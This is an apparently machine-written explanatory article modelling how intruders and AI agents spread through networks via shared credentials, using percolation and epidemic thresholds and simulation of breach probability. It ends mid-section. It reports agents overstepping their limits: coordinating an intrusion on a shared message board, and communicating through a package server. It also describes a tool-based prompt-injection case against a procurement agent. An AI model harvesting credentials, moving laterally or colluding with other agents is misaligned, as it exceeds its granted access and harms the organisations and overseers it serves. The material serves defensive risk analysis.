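# Percolation, epidemic thresholds and the reach of AI agents through shared credentials

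## Credentials, authentication graphs and AI agents

Lateral movement is an intruder's movement from the first computer system they entered to others in the same or connected networks. Intruders usually do this with credentials. A credential is anything that proves a right of access, such as a password, a cryptographic key, a logged-in session or an API token (a string of characters that a program sends with a request to show that it is authorized). An intruder with one working credential can often log in to a second system, find more credentials there and repeat the process. Security researchers have modelled this as contagion on a network, using tools from epidemiology and from percolation theory, the study of which parts of a network stay connected when each link or node works only with some probability.

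Those models now also apply to AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses actions and software tools carry them out. An agent needs credentials to do almost anything useful. It may go beyond its task because an outsider has manipulated it, or because it pursues its goal in a way nobody intended. In both cases it moves along much the same connections as a human intruder.

### How one login becomes many

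Large Windows networks mostly use a login service called Kerberos. *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) describes what happens when Alice, who works in human resources, arrives at the office in the morning. She types her password, and her computer uses it to get a ticket from a central server. The computer caches this ticket, meaning it keeps a copy for reuse. When Alice opens a shared folder, her computer uses the cached ticket to get a narrower one, valid only for that file server, and presents the new ticket there. Without the cache, she would have to type her password for every folder and printer.

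This convenience means that Alice's computer can now act as her, and so can anyone who controls it. Dunagan and colleagues stress that this is not a flaw in Kerberos. Any login service that spares people from typing passwords all day has to trust their machines in a similar way.

How long the danger lasts depends on the type of credential. *Connected Components and Credential Hopping in Authentication Graphs* (Hagberg, Lemons and colleagues, 2014) describes two types used in Windows. A machine holds a user's Kerberos tickets only while the user is logged in, and by default they expire after ten hours unless the machine renews them. NTLM, an alternative Microsoft scheme, leaves a scrambled form of the password on the machine that works in place of the password. It can stay there after the user logs out, until someone restarts the machine, and it works until the user changes the password.

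*Detecting Lateral Movement in Enterprise Computer Networks with Unsupervised Graph AI* (Bowman, Laprade and colleagues, 2020) describes an intrusion that needs no software flaw after the initial malicious email. Alice opens the attachment, but her account has few privileges, so the intruder cannot do much harm with it directly. However, Alice can access her department's file server, and Sally, the network administrator, has logged in to that server too. The intruder takes Sally's credential from the file server and uses it to enter the domain controller, the machine that manages logins for the whole network.

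The example leaves out two conditions. The intruder must have administrator rights on the file server, because permission to open files does not let one user read another's credentials from memory. Sally's login must also have left a reusable credential on the server. A Kerberos ticket valid only for the file server would not work on other machines. Both conditions hold often enough for intruders to spread widely. In an organisation with several hundred thousand users and machines, Dunagan and colleagues found that an intruder on almost any machine could go on to compromise many others.

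An intruder can use a credential found on one system to enter a second, take another credential there, and repeat. Powell (2019) calls this credential chaining in *The epidemiology of lateral movement*. The chains naturally meet and branch at servers that many people share. Kent and Liebrock (2013) point out in *Differentiating User Authentication Graphs* that an intruder with administrator rights on such a server gains the combined access of everyone whose credentials are cached there.

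### The authentication graph

An authentication graph maps these possibilities. Each node is a system, and an arrow (a directed edge) from A to B means that B accepts a credential available on A. The direction matters because Alice's desktop may hold a credential for the file server while the file server holds none for her desktop. A chain of thefts is a path through the graph. Powell draws an edge only where the credential gives administrator rights on the second system. This satisfies the first condition above, because an intruder with those rights can steal whatever credentials that system holds.

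Cached credentials account for a large share of the edges in an authentication graph. Powell first drew the graph for one real Windows network from the standing permissions of each system's local accounts, and got 8,747 edges. Adding the credentials that logged-in administrators had left on 362 systems raised the count to 547,334. Powell notes that these numbers are specific to that network, but the reason for the increase is general. Administrators have wide access, so each system where one logs in gains edges to everything that administrator can manage. The graph therefore changes during the day as people log in and out.

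Some authors use the term "authentication graph" differently. In the graph that Bowman and colleagues build, an edge records a login that took place. This works for detecting unusual logins, but it is a poor guide to where an intruder could go. The graph omits logins that would have worked but that nobody tried, and it includes logins that left no credentials to steal.

Hagberg and colleagues use a third kind of graph, with user credentials on one side and computers on the other. A line joins a credential to a computer if somebody has used the credential there. In their smallest example, credential U1 has lines to computers C1 and C2, and U2 has lines to C2 and C3. An intruder on C1 can use U1 to reach C2, steal U2 there, and use it to reach C3.

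Adding arrows makes the two-sided graph more exact. An arrow runs from each system to every credential it holds, and from each credential to every system that accepts it. Joining each system that holds a credential directly to every system that accepts it gives back the authentication graph. This is convenient, but it loses the information about which edges depend on the same credential.

That loss is serious when many machines accept one password. Suppose an office has 100 computers whose built-in administrator accounts all have the same password. The authentication graph then has 9,900 edges, one from each computer to each of the 99 others, and they all depend on that password. Suppose also that an intruder on one computer has an even chance of recovering it. A model that gives each of the 99 outgoing edges an independent 50% chance would have the intruder getting into about 50 computers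 nearly every time. In reality the intruder gets into all 99 or none. The average is the same, but a simulation that treats the edges as independent will give the wrong probability for the worst case.

Microsoft's *Local Administrator Password Solution (LAPS)* (2021) addresses this problem by giving the administrator account on each computer a different random password, which removes the whole block of edges. But it keeps the passwords in a central directory where authorised helpdesk staff can read them, so a stolen helpdesk account may still give access to many machines.

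### What an AI agent holds

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five other government agencies, gives a fair description of current AI agents. In its account, an agent has a language model, tools, outside data sources, memory, a way of planning, and permissions to act on other systems. A surrounding program gives the model a task, then runs the tool named in the model's output and returns the result to the model, repeating these last two steps until the task is done. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop and two standards that agents usually use. The Model Context Protocol is a common format for connecting models to tools, and OAuth is a standard for issuing tokens that let one program act on someone's behalf.

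A list of an agent's official tools understates what it can do. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) counts credentials, file permissions, network routes, tool endpoints, delegated tokens and services that will act on the agent's request as part of what an agent can do. An agent that can run commands on a developer's laptop can read its files, which often contain keys in plain text. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US standards institute NIST, lists configuration files, notes and logs as common places for such keys. Most of these keys work for anyone who presents them.

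Agents also borrow and share identities. NIST observes that people hand over their own logins because it is the quickest way to get an agent working. Copies of an agent started from one template all get the same token unless somebody arranges otherwise. Often the shared identity is a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 43% of organisations rely on shared service accounts for agents and 31% let agents operate under human identities. The survey had 228 responses, and a company that sells identity management for agents paid for it and helped to write the questions. The percentages count organisations, so they do not measure what share of agents work this way. Another Cloud Security Alliance survey is consistent with these results.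 It found that static API keys, passwords and shared service accounts were the most common ways for agents to log in.

The graph for agents differs only slightly from the office version. Its nodes also include the sandboxes (isolated environments) where agents run, the tools they call, code repositories, databases and cloud accounts. A token that 50 agents share and four services accept is one credential with 50 arrows coming in and four going out, or 200 linked edges in the authentication graph. A package server, from which programs download software libraries, is another junction because nearly every sandbox has to connect to it. Connecting to the server does not give an agent control of it, but an agent that did gain control could use any credentials stored there, like the intruder on Alice's file server.

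An agent can change systems through a service whose credentials it never sees. Suppose an agent is allowed to ask a deployment service to install software, and the service holds an administrator's token. The agent can then cause changes on every system the token gives access to. The graph should have a path from the agent through the service to those systems, but only for the actions the service will perform on request.

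### Reach, spreading instructions and pooled findings

The word "spread" can mean at least three things when people discuss agents, and each calls for a different model.

The authentication graph shows how far one agent can get, even without other agents. The agent starts somewhere, collects credentials and adds systems to the set it can use.

Agents can also pass instructions to one another without passing credentials. One agent writes a message, a document or a memory entry, and another reads it, acts on it and may pass it on. An instruction could reach a thousand agents this way without giving any of them new access. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore uses separate graphs for who has authority to do what and for where information comes from and where it can flow.

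The two graphs meet at an agent's tools, because the agent needs permission to call a tool and the text that the tool returns may contain an instruction. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a hypothetical case in which an attacker takes over a minor tool that a procurement agent uses. The attacker then uses the tool to get the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The instruction travels through the information graph, and the agent's own credentials allow the damage, so a model of only one graph would not capture the attack.

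Agents can also pool what they find. In 2026 OpenAI reported that its agents had used a package server to communicate with one another, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes agents using a shared message board to coordinate an intrusion. Pooling saves time, since one agent's discovery spares the others the search, but it does not always extend what the group can reach. If each credential works on its own, two agents together can reach the same systems that one or the other could reach alone. The group can reach more only when a step needs two things at once, for example when one agent has a database password and another is on the only machine with a network route to the database. An ordinary authentication graph cannot represent such a step. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) offers a formal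 method for finding risky combinations of permissions across agents. A positive result marks a configuration for review, but does not establish that any agents have used the combination or would do so.

### Breach probability and reach

Reach, one measure of a network's exposure, is the set of systems that an agent or intruder can get to from its starting point, or the expected size of that set when chance plays a part. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and permissions in agent systems, mentions a similar measure called impact scope, which is all the resources that a user or program can access in a graph of permissions. The popular term "blast radius" is sometimes narrower. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, it covers what a mistake or compromise can affect before a new authorisation decision is needed. Reach also includes systems beyond that point, because an agent or intruder can use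 a found credential to pass the next check without any person making a decision.

Breach probability is the probability that an intruder starting at a stated point reaches a stated target, under a stated model. The same network can have very different breach probabilities under different models. In Powell's basic model, credential theft always succeeds and nobody notices it, so the intruder eventually reaches every system that a path leads to. Other models give each edge some probability of failing, for example because the credential has expired or a firewall blocks the connection.

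In an example network of four systems, an agent runs on system A, where it holds a token that opens both B and C. Either B or C may expose a credential for the target, T. B could be a server that builds software, C a store of old log files, and T a customer database.

| System | Credentials available there | Credentials it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| A (start) | The agent's token | Not relevant here |
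| B | Possibly a credential for T | The agent's token |
| C | Possibly a credential for T | The agent's token |
| T (target) | Not relevant here | Any credential for T exposed on B or C |

The authentication graph has two certain edges, from A to B and from A to C, and two possible ones, from B to T and from C to T. If the token works and the agent has time to search both systems, the probability that it breaches T is the probability that at least one of B and C exposes a working credential. The expected reach, excluding A, is two systems plus that probability.

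Even here, some of the edges are linked. Revoking the agent's token cuts off its access to both B and C. The two routes to T may also depend on each other. If the same team set up B and C with the same script, a credential exposed on one is probably exposed on the other too. The second route then adds less risk than it seems to, and a calculation that treats the exposures as independent will overestimate the probability of a breach.

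## The mathematics of spread on networks

The example network has only four systems, so a reader can trace every route by hand. A company may have thousands of systems, and the number of routes grows much faster than the number of systems. Researchers use percolation theory to study how well connected the whole network is likely to be, without tracing each route.

### Bond percolation

Bond percolation keeps each edge of a network with probability T and removes it otherwise, independently of the other edges. The remaining network consists of clusters, which are groups of nodes still connected by paths. According to *Disentangling epidemics and percolation* (Hiraoka and Saramäki, 2026), Broadbent and Hammersley first formulated percolation as a mathematical model and gave the spread of blight through an orchard as an example.

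When T is small, the clusters are small. As T rises, they merge. A very large random network has a definite value of T, the percolation threshold, above which one cluster, the giant component, contains a fixed share of all the nodes. If the network doubles in size, the giant component doubles too, while the other clusters stay about the same size. Hébert-Dufresne and Allard (2018), in *Smeared phase transitions in percolation on real complex networks*, simulated a random network of 1,000 nodes with an average of ten edges each. Theory puts the threshold for that network at 0.1, and the results of all three of their detection methods were consistent with that value.

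In a network of logins, T is the probability that an intruder who controls one system crosses a given edge to the next. The cluster around the starting point is the set of systems the intruder ends up controlling. This cluster contains only a handful of systems for almost any starting point when T is below the threshold, but may include a large share of the network when T is above it.

### From epidemics to percolation

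Epidemiologists model spread by sorting individuals into states. In the SI model, everyone is either susceptible or infected, and the infected stay infected. Powell uses this model for an intruder who keeps control of every system they enter. The SIR model adds a third state, removed, for individuals who have recovered with immunity or died. On a computer network, a removed system could be one that defenders have cleaned and secured, or one with no credentials left to steal. In the SIS model, infected individuals recover but become susceptible again, like a server that defenders clean without changing the password the intruder used.

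None of these fits every intrusion. Powell also has a model in which detecting the intruder on one system ends the whole attack, whereas in the standard epidemic models individuals recover one at a time.

In *The spread of epidemic disease on networks* (2002), Newman connected the SIR model to bond percolation. Suppose an infected individual makes infectious contact with a neighbour at an average rate r and stays infectious for a time τ. The probability of at least one infectious contact is 1 − e^(−rτ). Newman calls the average of this probability over all pairs the transmissibility, T. For example, if an intruder crosses a given edge once every ten days on average, and defenders clean each system after five days, then rτ is 0.5 and T is about 0.39.

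Newman argued that if we mark every edge along which the infection passes, each edge is marked with probability T, and the final outbreak is the cluster that contains the first infected individual. This maps an epidemic, which unfolds over time, onto a fixed network with some edges missing. *The structure and function of complex networks*, a review of the field, lists the course of an outbreak over time among the things that the mapping cannot provide. An intruder who takes over a network in an afternoon therefore looks the same as one who needs a year, if T is the same.

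### Counting successors

We can find the threshold by counting how many further systems an intruder reaches from each new one. Here k is the number of edges at a system and E is an average over all systems, so E[k] is the average number of edges.

A system at the end of a followed edge is not a typical system. One with ten edges has ten ways in, and one with a single edge has only one, so the chance of arriving at a system is proportional to its k. One of its edges leads back to where the intruder came from, which leaves k − 1 for going on. The average number of onward edges is therefore E[k(k − 1)] / E[k], and the intruder crosses each with probability T. The average number of new systems from each newly compromised one is the reproduction number, R:

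R = T × (E[k²] − E[k]) / E[k]

If R is below one, each generation of compromised systems is smaller on average than the one before, and the spread dies out. The epidemic threshold is R = 1, which for undirected random graphs means T(E[k²] − E[k]) / E[k] = 1. Newman derives the same condition by a fuller method that gives the probability of every outbreak size.

Suppose every system has five edges. From each newly reached system, the intruder has four onward edges, so the threshold is T = 0.25. Below the threshold, the starting system has T × E[k] = 5T successors on average, because all five of its edges lead onward. Each successor begins a chain that averages 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R) systems, where R = 4T. Counting the starting system, the average outbreak has 6 systems at T = 0.2 and 31 at T = 0.24, and the formula gives infinity at T = 0.25.

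Above the threshold a large outbreak is possible but not certain. Let u be the probability that the spread from a newly compromised system dies out. It dies out only if each of the system's four onward edges either fails to transmit or leads to a system whose own spread dies out, so u = (1 − T + Tu)⁴. At T = 0.5 the solution is about 0.087. The starting system has five edges, so it has about a 95% chance of starting a large outbreak. That outbreak would also reach about 95% of the systems, because the two quantities are equal under bond percolation.

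The squared term in the formula gives systems with many edges a disproportionate effect. Newman checked this by simulating outbreaks on random networks of 100,000 nodes, in which most nodes had few edges and some had many. For one network, the formula gave a threshold of T = 0.329, and the simulations gave 0.32. A model in which anyone can infect anyone, with the same average number of transmissions, gave 0.558. A security team that relied on the average alone would therefore wrongly think such a network was safe at values of T between about 0.33 and 0.56.

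Extra connections do not help an intruder who has little time to use them. Newman considered a disease whose transmissibility is inversely proportional to an infected person's number of contacts, so that each person infects fewer than one other on average, however many people they know. Such a disease cannot cause an epidemic on any of these networks. An intruder with time for only one onward attempt from each system would likewise be unable to spread widely.

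### When transmissions succeed or fail together

Kenah and Robins (2007), in *Second look at the spread of epidemics on networks*, found a mistake in Newman's mapping. Bond percolation treats the edges from an individual as independent. But a person who stays infectious for a long time is more likely to infect each of their contacts, so the transmissions tend to succeed or fail together.

Their counterexample needs only two contacts per person. In its most extreme case, half of the people recover at once and infect nobody, and the other half stay infectious long enough to infect both contacts. The average probability of transmission to a contact, T, is therefore 0.5. The infection stops at the first person half of the time, but bond percolation predicts only 25% because it treats the two transmissions as independent.

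The correction doesn't change the threshold, the average outbreak size below it, or the share of the population that a large outbreak infects. The threshold and the average size depend on how many people each case infects on average, which is the same whether or not one person's transmissions are correlated. The share infected depends on the routes into each person, which start from different people with separate infectious periods. The probability that an outbreak takes off depends on the routes out of the first person, and Newman's mapping overestimates this probability. Kenah and Robins confirmed this in simulations where half of the population stayed infectious longer than the other half.

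They repaired the mapping by replacing each edge with two arrows, one in each direction. The modeller draws a random infectious period for each person and keeps only the arrows along which that person would transmit. The probability of a large outbreak is then the share of people who can reach the giant, mutually connected core by following the arrows. The size of the outbreak is the share of people who are reachable from the core. These two shares can be very different.

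Hiraoka and Saramäki have since shown that the simple version is exact only when transmissions are independent of one another and equally likely on every edge. The version with arrows is exact however strongly transmissions depend on one another, provided their probabilities stay the same throughout the outbreak. That condition fails when defenders revoke credentials after the first alert or when an intruder learns along the way.

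Shared credentials badly violate the independence condition, as in the office where 100 computers share one administrator password. A password that many machines accept acts like a long infectious period, because one success gives access to all of them.

### Following the arrows

Logins have a direction, so the threshold for an authentication graph needs separate counts of incoming and outgoing edges. Call these k_in and k_out. An intruder who follows an arrow arrives at a system with probability proportional to its k_in, and then has k_out arrows to follow. There is no need to subtract one, because the arrow the intruder came in by does not count among the outgoing ones. The reproduction number is

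R = T × E[k_in·k_out] / E[k_in]

and the threshold is again where it equals one. van Ieperen and Kryven (2020), in *Percolation of a strongly connected component in simple directed random graphs*, prove that this is where a giant strongly connected component appears, meaning a giant group in which every system can reach every other. The threshold is the same whether edges or whole systems fail at random. Their proof concerns networks that grow without limit, and it requires the largest number of arrows at any node to grow extremely slowly. In a network of a million nodes their bound comes to less than one arrow. For real networks the formula is thus an approximation, and one to check by simulation.

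The product k_in·k_out is large only for systems, such as Alice's file server, that are both easy to enter and useful once entered. If k_in and k_out are unrelated, the formula reduces to T × E[k_out], the average number of successful onward steps. If they rise together, the threshold falls. *Percolation in Directed Scale-Free Networks* explains how it can vanish in networks with very uneven degrees.

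The opposite pattern is also common, as in Powell's network. After he merged similar systems, the graph of standing local permissions had 3,389 systems, with an average of 2.6 outgoing arrows each. If incoming and outgoing arrows had been unrelated and every theft had succeeded, R would have been 2.6, well above the threshold. Yet an intruder who followed every chain of thefts to its end could reach only 2.9 other systems on average, about 0.3 more than they could enter directly. Much of the difference comes from two systems that each accepted credentials from 1,853 others and together received over 40% of all the arrows. Entering a system that holds few useful credentials gives an intruder little further access.

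Ignoring the directions of the links would give the wrong impression of this network, because 2,499 of its systems would then form a single connected piece. *Generalized percolation in random directed networks* gives one threshold for the appearance of a giant weakly connected component, which ignores direction, and another for a giant strongly connected component. Only the second threshold is relevant to how far an intruder can spread.

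Two-way links make a giant strongly connected component more likely. The review *Percolation on complex networks* (2021) reports that even a tiny share of them is enough to produce one in networks with very uneven degrees, provided that the degrees of neighbouring nodes are uncorrelated. A password that works on every machine where it is stored creates two-way links between all those machines.

### A threshold for shared credentials

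Modelling machines and credentials as a two-sided graph avoids the mistake of treating linked edges as independent. Newman derived the threshold for this kind of graph using a sexually transmitted disease that passes only between men and women. Machines and credentials can replace the two sexes because the intruder moves from a machine to a credential, and from that credential to more machines.

Assume that each credential opens exactly the machines on which it is stored, as a shared administrator password does. An intruder steals a given credential from a machine with probability a, and a stolen credential works on each other machine in its group with probability b. Someone who has just entered a machine already has the credential that opened it, so only the others on the machine count. These are its excess credentials. Each stolen credential opens the machines in its group apart from the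 one it came from, which are its excess machines. The reproduction number is

R = ab × (mean excess credentials per machine) × (mean excess machines per credential)

The two means have the same form as before and are (E[c²] − E[c]) / E[c] and (E[m²] − E[m]) / E[m], where c is the number of credentials on a machine and m is the number of machines per credential.

If every machine has 3 credentials and every credential opens 5 machines, the excesses are 2 and 4, so R = 8ab and the threshold is ab = 0.125. If an intruder recovers half of the credentials they look for and half of their attempted logins work, then ab = 0.25 and R = 2.

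For the office with one password, this formula gives R = 0, because each machine has only one credential and an intruder who has used it finds nothing new. Counting edges between machines would instead give 98 onward edges from each new machine and a very large R, although all those edges lead to the same 100 computers. The two-sided count correctly describes spread beyond the group, but the intruder may still compromise every computer in the office when R is zero.

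The same R can come with quite different risks. Consider two ways of getting ab = 0.25 in the example with 3 credentials per machine and 5 machines per credential, on a large random network:

| Theft succeeds (a) | Stolen credential works (b) | R | Chance of a large spread from a random machine | Share of machines lost if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 25% of the time | 2 | 94% | 51% |
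| 25% of the time | Always | 2 | 51% | 94% |

When theft is certain, nearly every starting point leads to a large spread, but many machines reject all the credentials that should open them. When theft is hard, about half of the starting points lead to no large spread. If a large spread begins, the intruder can try to steal each credential from many different machines, and one success opens the whole group. The threshold depends only on the product ab, so it does not distinguish these cases.

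A few credentials that open very many machines can greatly lower the threshold, even if the mean number of machines per credential stays the same. If 1% of credentials open 401 machines each and the other 99% open one, the mean is still 0.01 × 401 + 0.99 × 1 = 5. But a credential that works on 401 machines is also stored on 401 machines, so about 80% of the copies an intruder finds belong to this 1%. The mean excess rises from 4 to 0.01 × 401 × 400 / 5, or about 321. With two excess credentials per machine, R is about 642ab, and the threshold falls to ab = 0.0016, one-eightieth of its earlier value. Spread would reach this threshold if about one theft in 25 succeeded and one login in 25 worked.

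Even far above this threshold, most intrusions may fail to spread. Suppose each attempt to steal a credential succeeds 1% of the time and a stolen credential works half of the time. R is then 3.2, but an intruder on a random machine has only three credentials to try for and a 97% chance of stealing none of them. The average is high because in the remaining 3% of cases the intruder can gain hundreds of machines at once.

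API tokens often open different systems from the ones that hold them, so their excess counts need adjusting. For these tokens, R is ab times the average number of credentials stored on a newly entered machine, times the average number of machines that accept a credential found on one. If 50 agents share a token that four services accept, the intruder can use it to enter at most four services, though the extra copies make the intruder more likely to find it. The intruder can go further only if those services hold credentials for something else.

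### Reinfection and the largest eigenvalue

The SIS model describes an intruder who can reinfect systems after defenders clean them. An infected system infects each neighbour at rate β, and defenders clean it at rate δ. In 2003 Wang and colleagues proposed that the infection persists if the effective infection rate, β/δ, exceeds 1/λ₁. Here λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for each pair of connected systems and a 0 for every other pair.

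The threshold depends on the eigenvalue λ₁ because of how infection grows early on, when few systems are infected. The probability that a system is infected rises by β times the sum of its neighbours' probabilities and falls by δ times its own. Multiplying the list of probabilities by the adjacency matrix gives these sums for every system at once. After a while the fastest-growing pattern dominates, and its growth rate, βλ₁ − δ, is positive when β/δ > 1/λ₁. If every system has five neighbours, λ₁ is 5. For a central server with 100 clients that connect only to it, λ₁ is 10, the square root of 100, although the average system has about two connections.

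Wang and colleagues gave only an approximate argument for the condition. *Virus Spread in Networks* (Van Mieghem, Omic and Kooij, 2009) proved that it is exact under a mean-field approximation, which replaces the actual state of a system's neighbours with their average probability of infection. The real process has no sharp threshold on a finite network, because chance eventually cures every system at once, which ends the infection for good. In practice, the threshold separates infections that fade quickly from those that can last longer than anyone could observe.

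The approximation 1/λ₁ is cautious. According to *Exact Markovian SIR and SIS epidemics on networks and an upper bound* (2014), it is a lower bound on the exact threshold, so a network below 1/λ₁ is also below the exact threshold, and one slightly above 1/λ₁ may be too. The approximation is very close when every system connects to every other and less accurate for a hub with many clients.

*Heterogeneous Recovery Rates against SIS Epidemics in Directed Networks* (2014) applies the same condition to directed networks. The condition concerns whether an infection can persist, and gives little information about how many systems it can reach. If credentials lead only downward, from administrators' machines to ordinary ones, the graph has no loops and λ₁ is zero. No infection can then sustain itself once defenders start cleaning machines, but an intruder who starts at the top could enter every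 system before the infection dies out.

### Hubs and the vanishing threshold

A network is scale-free if the share of nodes with k edges falls off as a power of k, for example as 1/k^2.5. Most nodes then have few edges, but a few have an enormous number. When the power is between 2 and 3, the average number of edges per node stays finite as the network grows, but the average of its square, E[k²], grows without limit. R then also grows without limit, and the threshold for T falls towards zero.

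In *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (2001), Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found this for the SIS model and used it to explain a puzzle in records of 814 computer viruses from 1996 to 2000. Some types survived for more than a year on average while infecting only a tiny fraction of computers, even though antivirus software usually appeared within weeks. In older models, a virus could persist at such a low level only if its spreading rate was just above the threshold, which was hard to believe of so many viruses. A model without a threshold doesn't require this coincidence.

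Even without a threshold, an infection with a low spreading rate infects few nodes. In the simulated network, the share of infected nodes is roughly 2e^(−1/(3λ)), where λ is now the spreading rate relative to the rate of cure. This gives about 7% of the network at λ = 0.1, one node in 400 at 0.05, and about one in nine million at 0.02. A company could therefore have an infection that is above the threshold in theory and never find an infected machine.

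Every company's network is finite, so the degree of its largest node limits E[k²]. In a later paper, *Epidemic dynamics in finite size scale-free networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani calculated how much of the threshold this limit restores. For a network of about 10,000 nodes whose degree distribution falls off as 1/k^2.5, the threshold was still close to ten times lower than in a network with the same average degree but edges spread evenly across nodes. The credentials that open 401 machines have a similar effect on a much smaller scale, because a few credentials that each open many machines are enough to lower the threshold even without a power law.

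According to *Percolation on complex networks*, the threshold can also stay above zero in an infinite scale-free network if the edges are directed, because the nodes with the most incoming edges need not have many outgoing ones.

Hubs also matter when agents pass on conventions instead of access. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated 10,000 agents whose choices followed patterns extracted from four language models. They measured what share of agents had to stick to a new convention before the rest gave up the old one. On the network with the most uneven connections, the median was 3% if these committed agents were hubs, 16% if they were chosen at random and 35% if they had few connections. The formulas for credentials do not apply to this process, because a single working credential is enough to open a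 machine, whereas an agent's choice of convention depended on its memory of its last five interactions.

### Why company networks have no sharp threshold

A sharp threshold exists only in the limit of an infinite network. In a finite network, the largest cluster grows smoothly as T rises, so researchers have to choose the size at which they call it giant. Hébert-Dufresne and Allard use 1% of the network, which would be 30 systems in a company with 3,000.

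Size alone does not explain how blurred the change is in real networks. Hébert-Dufresne and Allard tried their three methods for finding the threshold on an American and a Polish power grid, on the links between Norwegian company boards, and on the web of trust of PGP, an encryption system whose users vouch for one another's keys. The three methods had agreed on the random network of 1,000 nodes, but on the real networks they often gave different values of T, and some gave more than one threshold or none. Some placed the threshold at a value of T where the largest cluster was already very large.

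The likely cause is that different parts of a network become connected at different values of T. Hébert-Dufresne and Allard built artificial networks to test this. In one, a dense core sat inside a sparse periphery. The core became connected first, and infection spread into the periphery at values of T well below those at which the periphery could have sustained it alone. In another, single edges joined several dense groups, and each group had its own threshold. These differences persisted in larger networks only if all the parts grew together. If the dense groups stayed the same size while the rest grew, the sharp threshold returned.

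A company network probably resembles both of these artificial networks. Its servers share administrators and form a dense core, and each office may have its own local password. Systems within a group also tend to have the same neighbours, so many of the successors counted in the formula are machines the intruder already has. The formula therefore overestimates R within the group, while the average over the whole company can hide a group that is far above its own threshold. Because the arrows have a direction, an intruder who starts on a desktop may not get far, while one who starts on an administrator's laptop can go almost anywhere.

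R is therefore a poor guide to the damage a company should expect. If the office with the shared password belongs to a company with 1,000 machines, and no other credentials link them, R is zero. An intruder who recovers that password still compromises a tenth of the machines.

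## Estimating breach probability by simulation

The reproduction number describes how an intrusion grows across a whole network. A security team often has a narrower question, such as how likely an intruder on one laptop is to reach the customer database. Engineers who work on telecommunications and power networks call this two-terminal reliability, the probability that two points stay connected when links fail at random.

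In *Approximating two-terminal network reliability*, Feng, Fu and Guo (2026) define the reliability of a directed graph whose arrows are each open independently, with their own probabilities. It is the probability that some path of open arrows leads from the start to the target. In a network of logins, this is the breach probability, so the defender wants it to be low, not high as an engineer would.

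### Why exact calculation is hard

The breach probability is easy to calculate in two cases. For a single chain of edges, it is the product of their probabilities. For several routes that share no edges, it is one minus the probability that all of them fail. Most networks don't reduce to these cases, because their routes split, rejoin and share edges.

To calculate the breach probability exactly, one can list every combination of open and closed edges and add up the probabilities of those that contain a path to the target. Four edges have 16 combinations, but 300 have more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so this method is impractical for Powell's graph with cached credentials, which had 547,334 edges.

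In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant gave a strong reason to think that no fast exact method exists. He defined a class of counting problems called #P (pronounced "sharp P"). A problem in the class NP is to decide whether a solution exists, and its counterpart in #P is to count the solutions. Two-terminal reliability is also a counting problem. If every edge is open half of the time, all combinations of open and closed edges are equally likely, so the reliability is the number of combinations that contain an open path between the two terminals, divided by the total number of combinations.

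Valiant showed that this problem is #P-complete, so a fast exact method for it would give a fast method for every problem in #P. It would also prove that P equals NP, which few researchers expect. Feng and colleagues note that the problem stays #P-complete in graphs without loops, and in planar graphs where no node has more than three edges. Simplifying a network's layout is therefore unlikely to make exact calculation feasible, but these results don't rule out good approximations.

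### The Monte Carlo method

A Monte Carlo estimate replaces the full list of combinations with a random sample of them. For a network of credentials, one run goes like this:

1. Draw the state of each credential once. This covers whether it is still valid and, for each system that holds a copy, whether an intruder there could steal it.
2. Open the edge from A to B if an intruder on A could steal a valid credential that B accepts.
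3. Search outward from the starting system along open edges until no new systems turn up.
4. Record whether the search found the target, and how many systems it found in total.

The analyst repeats the simulation N times with fresh random draws. The share of runs in which the agent reaches the target is the estimated breach probability, and the average number of systems it reaches per run is the estimated reach.

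Drawing credentials before edges preserves the correlation between edges that share a credential. If a token has expired in a given run, all the edges that depend on it are closed.

Laumanns and Zenklusen (2007), in *Estimation of Small s-t Reliabilities in Acyclic Networks*, draw the state of an edge only when the search reaches the node where that edge starts. This saves time in runs where the intruder gets stuck early. With shared credentials, the program must also store each draw until the run ends.

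Simulation can also model a database that requires both a password and a network route, by making that step available only once the intruder has both. If the analyst does not know where the credentials are, the program can sample their locations too. *D2M* (Freitas, Wicker and colleagues, 2020) did this for networks at Microsoft and Los Alamos.

The search follows every open edge, so the simulation estimates the probability that a usable route to the target exists. An intruder who might give up, run out of time or get caught will breach the target less often than that.

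### The example network in numbers

In this version of the four-system network from the first section, the intruder starts on A without the token and finds it there with probability 0.3. The token opens both B and C, and each independently leads to the target, T, with probability 0.5.

The intruder needs the token and at least one of the two onward routes, so the breach probability is 0.3 × (1 − 0.5²) = 0.225. In 70% of runs the intruder gets no further than A, in 7.5% they take B and C but not T, and in 22.5% they take all three. The expected reach is 0.825 systems beyond A.

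Treating the two paths as independent overstates the probability of a breach. Each path works with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so the chance that at least one works would be 1 − 0.85² = 0.2775. That is 23% too high, because it includes cases where the intruder finds the token for one path but not for the other, even though both paths use the same token. The error grows with the number of servers that accept the token. With ten servers, the true probability is still just under 0.30, but assuming independence gives 0.80. A simulation that draws edges separately converges to the same wrong number, and extra runs make the estimate look more precise without correcting it.

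If one script set up both B and C, so that either both expose a credential for T or neither does, the breach probability falls to 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.

*Static network reliability estimation under the Marshall-Olkin copula* (Botev, L'Ecuyer and colleagues, 2015) models this kind of dependence with shocks, random events that each knock out a whole group of links. Revoking a token is a shock because it closes every edge that relies on the token. Shocks can only make links fail together, so they cannot describe an administrator who is always logged in to exactly one of two machines, where the credential must be on the second if it is absent from the first. The basic simulation handles this case easily by randomly drawing which machine the administrator is using.

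### How many runs are enough

Each run is like a coin flip that comes up heads with probability p, so the estimate from N runs has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/N)

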